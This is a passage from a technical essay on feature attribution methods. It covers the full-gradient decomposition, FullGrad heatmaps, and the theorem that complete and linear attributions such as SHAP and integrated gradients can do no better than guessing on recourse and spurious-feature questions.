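A constant shift takes a network out of this favourable class. Correcting the biases for an offset $m$ changes the local function from $w \cdot x + b$ to $w \cdot x + (b - w \cdot m)$. Even if $b$ was zero, part of the output now generally comes from the bias, and a list of feature scores can't show that part.

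### Scoring the biases as well

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to extend the list. They treat each bias as the weight on an additional input that always equals 1, which turns any ReLU network into one without biases. The formula above then gives

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}(x),$$

where the sum runs over all the biases in the network. The *full-gradients* are the gradient $\nabla_x f$ together with one score, $b_i\, \partial f / \partial b_i$, for each bias. All of them are constant within a region, and with the input they recover the output exactly.

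In the flat example $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope is zero, the outer bias gets a score of 1 and the inner bias gets 0. The scores add up to the output of 1, but they attribute all of it to a bias, whereas IG with a baseline of 0 attributed it to the feature. A user who wants to know what the feature did learns only that a small change to it has no effect.

For the two-pixel picture from the constant-shift test, the decomposition is as follows.

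| | Black stored as 0 | Black stored as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Bias score | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The offset moves 3 units of output from the pixels to the bias. In general, it adds $\nabla f \cdot m$ to the input part and subtracts the same amount from the bias part. The decomposition therefore adds up to the output in both encodings, but its parts change with the encoding. In a linear model, the bias is the output when every stored pixel value is zero. Full-gradients therefore still compare the input with a zero baseline and list the baseline's output as a separate entry, although Srinivas and Fleuret present the method as a way to avoid choosing a baseline.

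They also describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, but neither property implies the other. Full-gradients have weak dependence but are not input invariant, since the bias score in the table changes under the shift. PatternAttribution keeps its scores under the shift, but it lacks weak dependence because its scores in the two-pixel model are $(0.8, 0.2)$ times the output and so vary within a region.

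The bias scores also depend on the network's implementation. For inputs above −1, the function $x$ is the same as $\max(0, x + 1) - 1$, but the first form has no biases and the second has two, with scores of 1 and −1. Full-gradients therefore lack implementation invariance. Reporting only $w$ and the single number $b$ would avoid this problem and keep both weak dependence and recoverability. Full-gradients split $b$ among the neurons to produce heatmaps.

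### The FullGrad heatmap and its tests

In a convolutional network, the bias scores of each layer form a grid that matches positions in the picture. FullGrad, the heatmap version of the method, takes absolute values, rescales each grid to the range 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the picture, and adds all the grids to the one for gradient times input. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the result is still a saliency map and so can't have both properties. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that FullGrad omits the biases of fully connected layers and that nobody had established how to adapt it to tables or text.

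The rescaling has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. Each channel of a convolutional layer has a single bias, which multiplies every entry in that channel's grid. If we rescale the channels separately, as the printed formula does, the size of the bias cancels, so a bias of 0.01 contributes as much to the heatmap as a bias of 10. The heatmap then shows where the neurons' slopes are large and hardly depends on how much of the output the biases produced.

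Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16 network. They blackened the pixels that each method ranked lowest and measured the change in the output. They didn't remove the highest-ranked pixels because doing so created so many artificial edges that several methods did no better than random removal. Blackening the pixels chosen by FullGrad changed the output less than blackening those chosen by Grad-CAM, the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG. In a second test, on CIFAR100, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from each picture and trained a new network on what was left. Removing the pixels chosen by FullGrad reduced the new network's accuracy the most. The paper shows both results as curves, without a table of values.

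It reports results from two tests on MNIST. The first removes pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 and measures how far the log odds move towards 3. The second blackens the lowest-ranked pixels and measures the fractional change in output.

| Method | 8 to 3 (higher is better) | 50% removed (lower is better) | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
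| IG | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

The results in the first column vary widely between pictures, with standard deviations from 8 to 21, so the order of the top methods means little. IG wins the removal test, probably because the test suits it. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel a score of zero, and most of an MNIST picture is black. Blackening pixels that are already black changes nothing, which would explain the perfect result at 50%. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest a similar explanation. They recommend choosing how to process the heatmap according to the test that matters for the application, which leaves the user without a single right heatmap.

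### Whether the bias scores do the work

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, argues that FullGrad succeeds because it combines information from many layers and that the bias scores themselves are not the reason. If $h_k$ are the activities of the neurons in any one layer, then

$$f(x) = \sum_k h_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k} + (\text{bias scores of all later layers}).$$

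Every layer therefore gives its own exact decomposition of the output, and full-gradients are the case where the layer is the input. Grabska-Barwińska compared the activity scores $h_k\, \partial f / \partial h_k$ with the bias scores by removing the lowest-ranked parts of a picture until the network changed its classification. A better heatmap allows more of the picture to be removed before this happens. The activity scores did better in every layer of VGG-16, and summing those from the top three layers was enough to beat FullGrad. Her version of FullGrad combined the bias scores by layer instead of by channel, so it differed slightly from the published method.

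She also tested whether an exact total matters by gradually reducing the biases of a ResNet-50 network to zero while retraining it. The network kept more than 99% of its performance, and the activity scores in every layer then added up to the class score. The best heatmaps did not improve, so she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her experiments support this for finding the important parts of a picture, but they don't cover uses where the total matters, such as explaining how a model arrived at an insurance premium.

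Networks trained with biases rely on them. When Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero without retraining, most of the modern classifiers she examined stopped working. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part of the output alone classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. The bias part can do this because $b$ differs between regions and so carries information about the picture.

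### Networks that are not piecewise linear

Transformers multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, so they have no regions with a fixed $w$ and $b$. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that when a network multiplies two components that each satisfy the full-gradient formula, the scores add up to twice the output. For example, when the product model $x_1 x_2$ from the first section outputs 6, its gradient times input totals 12. Division makes the scores cancel to zero, and layer normalization, a standard transformer step that divides by a standard deviation, comes close to this. Across seven vision models, the total of the full-gradient scores differed from the output by 11.0 on average.

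Srinivas and Fleuret proposed handling other nonlinear functions by treating the part of the output that the slopes don't account for as an implicit bias. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, that bias would be −6. Including it makes the total equal the output by definition, but the bias and the slopes change with every input, so there are no linear regions for weak dependence to apply to.

Mehri and colleagues instead change the slopes, scaling some down and treating some factors as constants. Their correction brought the average error to 0.0 and improved the heatmaps in deletion tests. In one of the models, leaving out the bias scores reduced performance by only 0.2% to 0.4%, whereas leaving out the correction for layer normalization reduced it by 9% to 34%. For the product model, halving the true slopes $(3, 2)$ to $(1.5, 1)$ gives the scores $(3, 3)$, which add up to 6. But the halved slopes no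 longer describe how the output responds to a small change in either feature.

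## The theorem that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing

The first section ended with two models that receive the same score for a feature, even though raising the feature lowers one model's output and raises the other's. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, such pairs exist for every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and marginal SHAP. Their theorem about guessing follows from this result. They posted the work in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

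### Choosing between two behaviours

Suppose a lender's model gives higher outputs to better applicants, and a rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help her. Here, income is feature $j$, and we choose a distance $\delta$ to define a neighbourhood from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. The applicant has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as income rises within this neighbourhood. A hospital worried about a watermark has to decide instead whether the output stays constant as the watermark changes or varies by at least some minimum amount.

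Statisticians call the first description in such a pair the null hypothesis and the second the alternative. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the model class, the set of functions that the user knows the model belongs to. $H_0$ contains the models in $\mathcal{F}$ that fit the null, and $H_1$ contains those that fit the alternative.

A test is any rule for choosing between the two hypotheses using only the list of attribution scores, $\Phi(f)$. Its output, $h(\Phi(f))$, is the probability that the user rejects the null. The test "reject if income has a positive score" outputs only 0 or 1, but tests may also decide at random in doubtful cases.

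Bilodeau and colleagues grade a test by its specificity and sensitivity:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value over the set, so specificity and sensitivity are both worst-case values. A specificity of 0.9 means the test keeps a true null at least 90% of the time, whichever null model the user faces. In the usual terms, specificity is one minus the rate of type I errors (rejecting a true null), and sensitivity is one minus the rate of type II errors (keeping a false one). The paper swaps these two labels, but the mistake doesn't affect the result.

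A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Random guessing ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability $p$, so its specificity is $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is $p$. These add up to 1, so a test does better than guessing only if its specificity and sensitivity add up to more than 1.

### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that the baseline distribution $\mu$ puts some weight outside the neighbourhood:

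$$\Pr_{X \sim \mu}\big(|X_j - x_j| > \delta\big) > 0.$$

For a single baseline $b$, this means $b_j$ is more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$. The assumption usually holds in practice. A background set of past applicants will include people whose incomes are far from hers, and the pixel values in a black image are far from those of any bright pixel.

The second assumption is that the class is rich enough. Take any local behaviour $g$ that the user considers possible in the neighbourhood. For all slopes $a$ and $b$, the class must contain a function that follows $g$ inside the neighbourhood and continues as a straight line on either side:

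$$f(t) = \begin{cases} g(t) & \text{if } |t - x_j| \le \delta, \\ g(x_j + \delta) + a\,(t - x_j - \delta) & \text{if } t > x_j + \delta, \\ g(x_j - \delta) + b\,(x_j - \delta - t) & \text{if } t < x_j - \delta. \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the value of feature $j$, and the model ignores the other features. ReLU networks meet the assumption when $g$ is piecewise linear, because they need only one more bend at each edge of the neighbourhood. Polynomials of a fixed degree don't meet it, since their values on even a short interval determine them everywhere. Networks with smooth activation functions don't meet it either, because they can't form exact corners. But large enough ones can approximate a corner as closely as one likes, so not meeting the assumption exactly doesn't protect them from the problem the theorem describes.

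### Any behaviour can have any score

The theorem depends on a construction that the paper states as Theorem 3.4. Under the two assumptions, for every local behaviour $g$ and every number $c$, the class contains a model that matches $g$ in the neighbourhood and for which feature $j$ receives the score $c$.

To prove it, recall that completeness and linearity together determine the score in a model with one active feature. It must be

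$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X_j).$$

Now give the two outer lines the same slope $s$, measured moving away from the neighbourhood. For a baseline draw $X$, let $\bar X_j$ be the point of the neighbourhood nearest to $X_j$, and let $D$ be the distance by which $X_j$ lies outside it, with $D = 0$ if it lies inside. Then $f(X_j) = g(\bar X_j) + sD$ in every case, and the score is

$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, g(\bar X_j) - s\, \mathbb{E} D.$$

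By the first assumption, $\mathbb{E} D$ is greater than zero. We can therefore solve for the slope that produces the score $c$:

$$s = \frac{g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, g(\bar X_j) - c}{\mathbb{E} D}.$$

By the second assumption, the class contains the function with this slope. (The averages have to be finite, which they are if the feature has a limited range.)

This can happen even with one feature. Suppose the feature ranges from −3 to 3, the applicant is at $x = 0$, the neighbourhood is $[-1, 1]$, and the only baseline is at 2. Any complete method then gives the score $f(0) - f(2)$. The first model rises with slope 1 up to $x = 1$ and then falls with slope −1. Its output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so the score is 0. The second model is the negative of the first, falling up to $x = 1$ and then rising, so its score is also 0, even though the applicant should get opposite advice under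 the two models.

There is nothing special about zero. If the first model instead falls with slope −6 beyond the point 1, its output at the baseline is $1 - 6 = -5$ and its score is 5. If the second continues to fall but with slope −4, its output at the baseline is $-1 - 4 = -5$ and its score is 5 too. The same can be done for a model that is flat throughout the neighbourhood. Each cell of this table gives the slope beyond the point 1 that produces the score at the top of the column:

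| Behaviour on [−1, 1] | Score −5 | Score 0 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Flat | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Falls with slope −1 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

The three models in a column have the same score even though their local behaviour differs. The scores across a row are −5, 0 and 5, although its three models are identical in the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user can't infer a model's local behaviour from its score, or its score from its local behaviour.

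The models in the last column are also about as simple as nonlinear models can be. The rising one is

$$t - 7\max(0, t - 1)$$

and the falling one is $-t - 3\max(0, t - 1)$, so a ReLU network with three hidden neurons can compute either of them.

All nine models output 0 at the input, so showing the user the prediction as well as the scores would not help. Showing her the output at the baseline would not help either, because she can already work it out from the prediction and the scores.

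The argument also works for a spread-out baseline. If the baseline is uniform from −3 to 3, a third of the draws fall inside the neighbourhood, and $\mathbb{E} D$ is $2/3$. The rising and the falling model both get a score of 5 if their output drops by 7.5 for every unit beyond the neighbourhood, on both sides. The less weight the baseline puts outside the neighbourhood, the steeper this drop has to be. With a uniform baseline from −1.1 to 1.1, the output has to drop by 1,100 per unit.

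The construction no longer works if the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. With a baseline of 0.5, the rising model scores −0.5 and the falling model scores 0.5, whatever they do beyond 1. The sign then gives the right answer for any model that only rises or only falls in the neighbourhood, as long as the user reverses it to account for the baseline being above the input.

### From a shared score to the guessing bound

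The main result, Theorem 3.3, is that under the same assumptions every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

The proof from Theorem 3.4 takes five steps.

1. Choose a local behaviour $g_0$ that fits the null, a local behaviour $g_1$ that fits the alternative, and any number $c$.
2. By Theorem 3.4, there is a model $f_0$ in $H_0$ that follows $g_0$ and a model $f_1$ in $H_1$ that follows $g_1$, and both give feature $j$ the score $c$. Both ignore the other features, which therefore score zero. The two complete lists of scores are identical.
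3. The test receives the same list from both models, so it rejects the null with the same probability, $p$.
4. Specificity is a minimum over all null models, including $f_0$, so it is at most $1 - p$. Sensitivity is a minimum over all alternative models, including $f_1$, so it is at most $p$.
5. Since $p$ is at least $\text{Sens}(h)$, we have $\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - p \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$.

The proof uses only models without interactions. Most real networks have interactions, but adding such networks to the class can't raise a minimum over that class, so the bound still holds.

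Because $c$ was arbitrary, the same steps give a stronger bound. Specificity is at most $1 - p$, where $p$ is the *largest* rejection probability that any $c$ produces, and sensitivity is at most the *smallest*. Their sum is therefore at most 1 minus the difference between these two probabilities. So a test whose rejection probability varies with the score of feature $j$ in these models does strictly worse than a coin flip, judged by its worst-case sensitivity and specificity.

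The rule "reject if the score is positive" has a specificity of 0 because it always rejects the falling model with a score of 5, which is a null model. Its sensitivity is also 0 because it never rejects the rising model with a score of −5, which is an alternative model. The opposite rule has the same specificity and sensitivity.

### How much to read into a worst case

The sign rule could usually be right and still have those zeros. Suppose 90% of the models of each kind that training actually produces bend so little that one fixed sign rule classifies them correctly. The rule would be right nine times out of ten, but because of the other 10%, its specificity and sensitivity would both be 0, the same as for a rule that is always wrong.

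The theorem rules out any guarantee, based on the scores and the model class alone, that a user's conclusion about the model is better than a guess. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the user "cannot conclude" that she does better, and they write in the abstract that complete and linear methods "can provably fail" to improve on guessing. Whether these methods fail in the networks people train is a separate question, which the paper addresses with an average-case result and experiments.

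There are good reasons to want the guarantee anyway. Statisticians define a test's type I error rate as the highest rate over all the possibilities that the null allows, because the user doesn't know which of them is true. To replace the worst case with an average, she would need to know how often training produces each kind of model. If she did know, she could use Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid \Phi)}{\Pr(H_0 \mid \Phi)} = \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_0)} \times \frac{\Pr(\Phi \mid H_1)}{\Pr(\Phi \mid H_0)}.$$

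Theorem 3.4 shows that models of both kinds can produce the same scores, but the last fraction depends on how common those models are and could be far from 1. The scores would then be evidence, but that evidence would come from knowledge about training that neither completeness nor linearity provides.

The worst case is also the natural standard when somebody has a motive to mislead. A lender who wants income to appear helpful can choose the model, so an auditor can't assume it is typical. In the one-feature example, the lender wouldn't need the long sloping lines. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2, so a narrow dip around 2 would be enough, and if no real applicant is near the baseline, nobody's decision would change. A background set drawn from real applicants makes this harder, because the lender would have to change the outputs for many of them.

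### Users who know more about the model

A user often knows something beyond the model class. Smoothness is an obvious candidate. Suppose she knows that the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. In the example, the score splits into two parts:

$$f(0) - f(2) = \big[f(0) - f(1)\big] + \big[f(1) - f(2)\big].$$

The second part is at most $L$. If the score is greater than $L$, the first part must be positive, so raising the feature from 0 to 1 would lower the output. With $L = 6$, a score of 7 would prove this, but the table shows that a score of 5 would not.

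So Theorem 3.4 no longer holds under smoothness, since some behaviours now rule out some scores. The guessing bound still holds, because the proof of Theorem 3.3 needs only one score that both hypotheses allow, and the two models with a score of 0 have no slope steeper than 1. Specificity and sensitivity still can't add up to more than 1, even though the user can now draw a firm conclusion whenever the score is extreme. This seems to me the clearest sign that these two worst-case measures leave out something a user would care about.

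*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about smoothness using a different method. It evaluates SHAP against definitions from formal explainability, a logic-based approach to explanation, and presents regression models whose SHAP scores are unsatisfactory by those definitions.

Knowing that an effect has only one direction, without knowing which, makes the score much more informative. For example, some lenders require their models to be monotone in income, meaning that the output either never falls or never rises as income goes up. With a single baseline at 2, a model that rises throughout has a negative score and a model that falls throughout has a positive one, so the sign identifies the direction without error.

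This advantage can disappear when the baseline is a distribution, as it usually is for SHAP. Suppose the baseline is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and consider two models that both output 0 at the input 0. The first has slope 3 below zero and slope 1 above it, so it outputs −6 and 2 at the two baselines. The second has slope −1 below zero and slope −3 above it, so it outputs 2 and −6. Both average −2 over the baselines and therefore get a score of 2 at the input 0, even though the first model rises everywhere and the second falls everywhere.

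The user may also know that the model fits its training data well, which tells her roughly what it outputs at the data points. If the input and the baseline are among those points, she already knows roughly what $f(0)$ and $f(2)$ are. In a one-feature model the score is the difference between these two outputs, so it adds less the more accurately she knows them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how far an explanation narrows down the model class, which makes the role of prior knowledge explicit. By this measure, SHAP scores are informative to someone who knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not to someone who knows only that it is a decision tree.

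### Features with few values and features that are correlated

The theorem is about features that vary continuously. For a feature with only two values, the outcome depends on interactions. In a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, suppose the applicant has the value 1 and the baseline has the value 0 with probability $q$. Her score is then

$$\phi_j = q\,\big[f_j(1) - f_j(0)\big],$$

which has the right sign for the only change she could make. If $q = 0$, the baseline always has the same value as the applicant and the score is zero for every model. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, warn that this mistake is easy to make with yes-or-no features.

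Interactions can give a feature's SHAP score the wrong sign even when features take only two values. Suppose a model of two such features has outputs $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(1,0) = 4$, $f(0,1) = 3$ and $f(1,1) = 2$. At the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, switching on the first feature adds 4 if it happens before the second is switched on and subtracts 1 if it happens after, so its SHAP score is the average, 1.5. Switching the feature off would raise the output from 2 to 3, though a user might conclude from the positive score that the feature is helping her.

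Counts behave more like continuous features. An applicant with three late payments may want to know what two or four would mean, but the baseline is zero late payments. The outputs at two, three and four do not constrain the output at zero, so a rich enough class again contains a model for every combination of behaviour and score.

Correlation between features matters because the proof covers only marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP is complete, but it lacks the linearity that the proof uses. Enouen and Liu work through a model that contains the term $x_1$, with two normally distributed features whose correlation is $\rho$. The contribution of that term to the conditional SHAP scores is

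$$x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} x_2 \quad \text{for the first feature and} \quad \tfrac{\rho}{2} x_2 \quad \text{for the second.}$$

The term adds to the second feature's score without containing that feature, which linearity forbids.

This gap in the proof does little to exempt conditional SHAP from the result. For any model $f(x_1)$ that uses only the first of two features, the conditional SHAP scores depend on just three numbers: the prediction $f(x_1)$, the average output over the data, and the average output over cases with the applicant's value of $x_2$. Two models that agree on all three get the same scores. Whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, adjusting its two slopes, one on each side, is generally enough to match the two averages. When the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP coincide, so the theorem applies as it stands.

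### The reply that SHAP measures height

Enouen and Liu also give the most developed reply to the theorem. They argue that SHAP measures the height of a feature's curve, whereas questions about recourse and spurious features concern its slope or flatness. They call tests of SHAP on those questions "ill-posed".

Their example is the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2),$$

with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $x_1 = 1/4$ the cosine is zero, and so is the SHAP score of $x_1$. Nobody who looked at the whole curve would conclude that the model ignores $x_1$, and Enouen and Liu recommend looking at the whole curve.

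They therefore replace the single list of scores with the SHAP trace, which is all the lists one gets by changing one feature at a time across its range. They say a user with the trace can easily answer every question in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. This is true in the one-feature example. At the input 0.5, the rising model from the last column of the table has an output of 0.5 and a score of 5.5, and the falling model has an output of −0.5 and a score of 4.5. The user can tell them apart just by checking whether the score went up or down from 5.

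However, completeness makes this success less impressive. At every changed input, the scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so the trace contains the outputs the user was asking about. She could have obtained them by running the model once on each changed input, whereas a SHAP calculation takes many evaluations. The reply is more useful to someone who already has the curves, for instance because the model is a sum of one-feature functions that can be plotted.

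Enouen and Liu regard interactions as SHAP's real weakness. They prove that SHAP can settle every question about the models in a class, even with the trace, only if those models have no interactions. They add that Bilodeau and colleagues' tests can't expose this weakness, because each test changes a single feature. That is too strong if the user reads only the changed feature's own curve. The model

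$$f(x_1, x_2) = -3x_1 + 4x_1 x_2$$

rises with slope 1 in $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, the SHAP score of $x_1$ is the average of $-3x_1$ and $x_1$, which is $-x_1$. Its curve slopes down while the output goes up. Adding the second feature's score, $2x_1$, recovers the output, but few users would think to add up all the scores to learn about one feature.

In their reply, Enouen and Liu advise training a second model that is a sum of one-feature functions and comparing its accuracy with the original's. If the two match, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. In their own comparisons, the accuracies did not always match. On data about which trees cover a patch of forest, the additive model reached 72.4% accuracy and an ordinary network 80.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 33.2% and 65.0%.

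Passing this check does not protect a user who has only one list of scores. Every model in the table above would pass perfectly, because each has a single feature and therefore no interactions. The check supports reading SHAP as a set of curves, as Enouen and Liu intend, but a rejected applicant who receives five numbers with her letter doesn't have the curves.

### Whether the theorem is surprising or discouraging

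*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects instead that the theorem is unsurprising, because a linear explanation obviously can't capture a highly nonlinear model. It argues that failures on simple functions would be more worrying, and its own theorems show such failures for a single group of correlated features. However, the impossibility theorem requires a rich class of models only so that the user can't rule out the counterexamples in advance, and the counterexamples can be as simple as a line with one bend.

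*Sum-of-Parts* also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results and no clear way forward. But they do suggest running the model on changed inputs, and they prove that this can work when the output doesn't change too steeply.

The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more broadly. It accepts many criticisms of explanation methods as guidance for research but rejects "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until its theory is complete. The theorem is compatible with that position as long as the user has a reason besides the axioms to trust the inference, such as a record of how often the method was right on similar models. It counts against using the axioms as the reason, because the proof derives the failure from completeness and linearity.

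## Recourse and spurious features: the failure in trained networks

The impossibility theorem covers any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to the practical questions of whether raising a feature's value raises the output and whether changing it affects the output at all. They then test how well attributions answer these questions for networks trained on real data.

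### Two practical questions as hypothesis tests

For recourse, an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the model's output. Write $f(t)$ for the output when her income is $t$ and her other features stay the same. Given a distance $\delta$ and a distribution $\nu$ of changed incomes, such as a uniform one, the null hypothesis is that the output is higher on average above her income than below it:

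$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \nu}\big[f(t) \mid x_j \le t \le x_j + \delta\big] > \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \nu}\big[f(t) \mid x_j - \delta \le t \le x_j\big].$$

The alternative contains all other models, including those that ignore income.

A line through $x_j$ satisfies the null hypothesis if it rises and the alternative if it falls. By the main theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can distinguish models with these two behaviours better than guessing. The same bound holds for the full hypotheses because they contain these models. This is the recourse half of the paper's Corollary 3.9.

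The other half is about spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, and its printed definition contains a mistake. Under the null hypothesis, the output is zero throughout the interval from $x_j$ to $x_j + \delta$, and under the alternative, its absolute value reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that interval. A model that outputs 0.7 whatever the watermark looks like would therefore count as sensitive to the watermark if $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 or less. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the constants $0$ and $\varepsilon$ as the two behaviours for the proof, but a model with either behaviour ignores the feature locally, and anyone who could see the prediction could immediately tell which behaviour the model had.

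The intended claim is still true. Their conference poster describes the task as deciding whether the model is constant in the feature, and the main theorem applies directly to the pair

$$g_0(t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g_1(t) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\,(t - x_j).$$

The first behaviour is flat, while the second changes the output by $\varepsilon$ at the edge of the neighbourhood. Both output 0 at $x_j$, so the prediction there doesn't help tell them apart. The paper uses a similar pair in another proof, for a task that measures how much the output changes from $f(x)$.

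### Near-zero scores in a study of cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues' main example of how people use attributions for such questions is a 2021 *Nature* study in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values near zero as "no effect". Liu and colleagues used their framework, Trial Pathfinder, to emulate completed lung-cancer trials with the records of tens of thousands of patients. The features are eligibility criteria, and the output is the hazard ratio for survival, which is below 1 when treated patients die at a lower rate. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding it, over all combinations of the other criteria.

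Such an average can be zero even when every change is substantial. Suppose a trial has two criteria, A and B, and the hazard ratios are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.85 |

Adding criterion A lowers the hazard ratio by 0.05 when criterion B is absent and raises it by 0.05 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is zero. But dropping A from a trial that applies both criteria lowers the hazard ratio from 0.85 to 0.80.

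The main theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the Shapley calculation treats each criterion as either applied or not. The zero in the table comes from an interaction between the criteria.

The study's practical conclusion has other support. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the criteria, the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio changed by only 0.05 on average. This result comes from evaluating the trial with the changed criteria, so it doesn't depend on interpreting a Shapley value, as the inference about a single criterion with a value near zero does.

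### How often the sign is wrong on average

The worst-case bound leaves open whether attributions usually point in the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a class of very simple models,

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

where $n \ge 2$ is fixed and $a$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is $x = 1$, and the baseline distribution satisfies $1/2 < \mathbb{E} X^n < 1$. Their Proposition 3.10 states that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

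Completeness gives the score, and differentiation gives the slope:

$$\phi = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E} X^n) - (1 - \mathbb{E} X), \qquad f'(1) = na - 1.$$

The printed proof leaves out $\mathbb{E} X$, which is harmless if the baseline has a mean of zero. The score is then positive only if $a > 1/(1 - \mathbb{E} X^n)$, which is more than 2. The slope is positive whenever $a > 1/n$, which is at most $1/2$. Every $a$ between $1/2$ and 2 therefore gives a rising model a negative score, and a normal draw lands in that range 28.6% of the time. The signs disagree only for positive $a$, so the probability of disagreement stays below one half.

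For $n = 2$ and a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is positive only if $a > 2.78$, and the signs disagree for about 31% of models. A fixed baseline of 0.8 also satisfies the printed condition, because $0.8^2 = 0.64$. But its mean is 0.8, so the score is positive when $a > 0.2/0.36 = 0.56$, and the signs disagree for only about 2% of models. The proposition is therefore false as printed and must also require the baseline to have mean zero.

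The fixed baseline does well because it is close to the input, so the average slope between the two is close to the slope at 1. A fixed baseline of −0.8 also satisfies the printed condition and again gives a disagreement of about 31%.

With the baseline of ±0.8, using the score's sign to predict whether the output rises or falls gives the wrong answer 30.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 30.9% for always answering "the output falls". The rates are close because the score is negative for all but about 0.3% of models.

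With that baseline, however, the score equals $0.36a - 1$, so a user who knew the model class could calculate $a$ from it. The slope is positive exactly when the score is above −0.82, so moving the threshold from 0 to −0.82 would give the right answer for every model. The proposition is about reading the score's sign and does not extend to tests that use its size.

### Experiments on eight datasets

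Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks in the ordinary way on each of eight datasets, from different random starts, and tried many thresholds. Five of the datasets were tabular, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, except on the abalone data, where the networks predict a number and the mean squared error was 4.5.

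For each network, they took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, with the feature's values evenly spaced within 10% of its range on either side of the original value, and ran the network on each copy. They used the outputs to determine the true answers and the attribution scores to determine the user's answers.

| | Recourse | Spurious features |
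|---|---|---|
| The true answer is yes if | the average output is higher for increases than for decreases | the variance of the output is above the 80th percentile for 100 other examples |
| The user answers yes if | the score is above a threshold | the absolute score is above a threshold |

Because the spurious-feature task uses the variance of the output, it avoids the mistake in the printed definition.

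They repeated both tasks with 40 thresholds and plotted the results as receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which show sensitivity against the false positive rate. A perfect test reaches the top left corner, and random guessing gives the diagonal. These rates are averages over examples and features, whereas the theorem is about worst cases, so the curves could lie far from the diagonal without contradicting the theorem.

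The curves for SHAP and IG nevertheless lay near the diagonal, which represents random guessing, in almost every experiment. IG usually did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum, though both were often close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but in many cases failed to beat guessing. On images, every method was close to the diagonal. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so slopes are a better guide to how they respond.

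The results were similar for changes of 1% to 50% of the feature's range. The poster adds that the tests' accuracy did not beat guessing either. Accuracy has to be compared with guessing separately because a guesser can be right more than half the time if one answer is more common.

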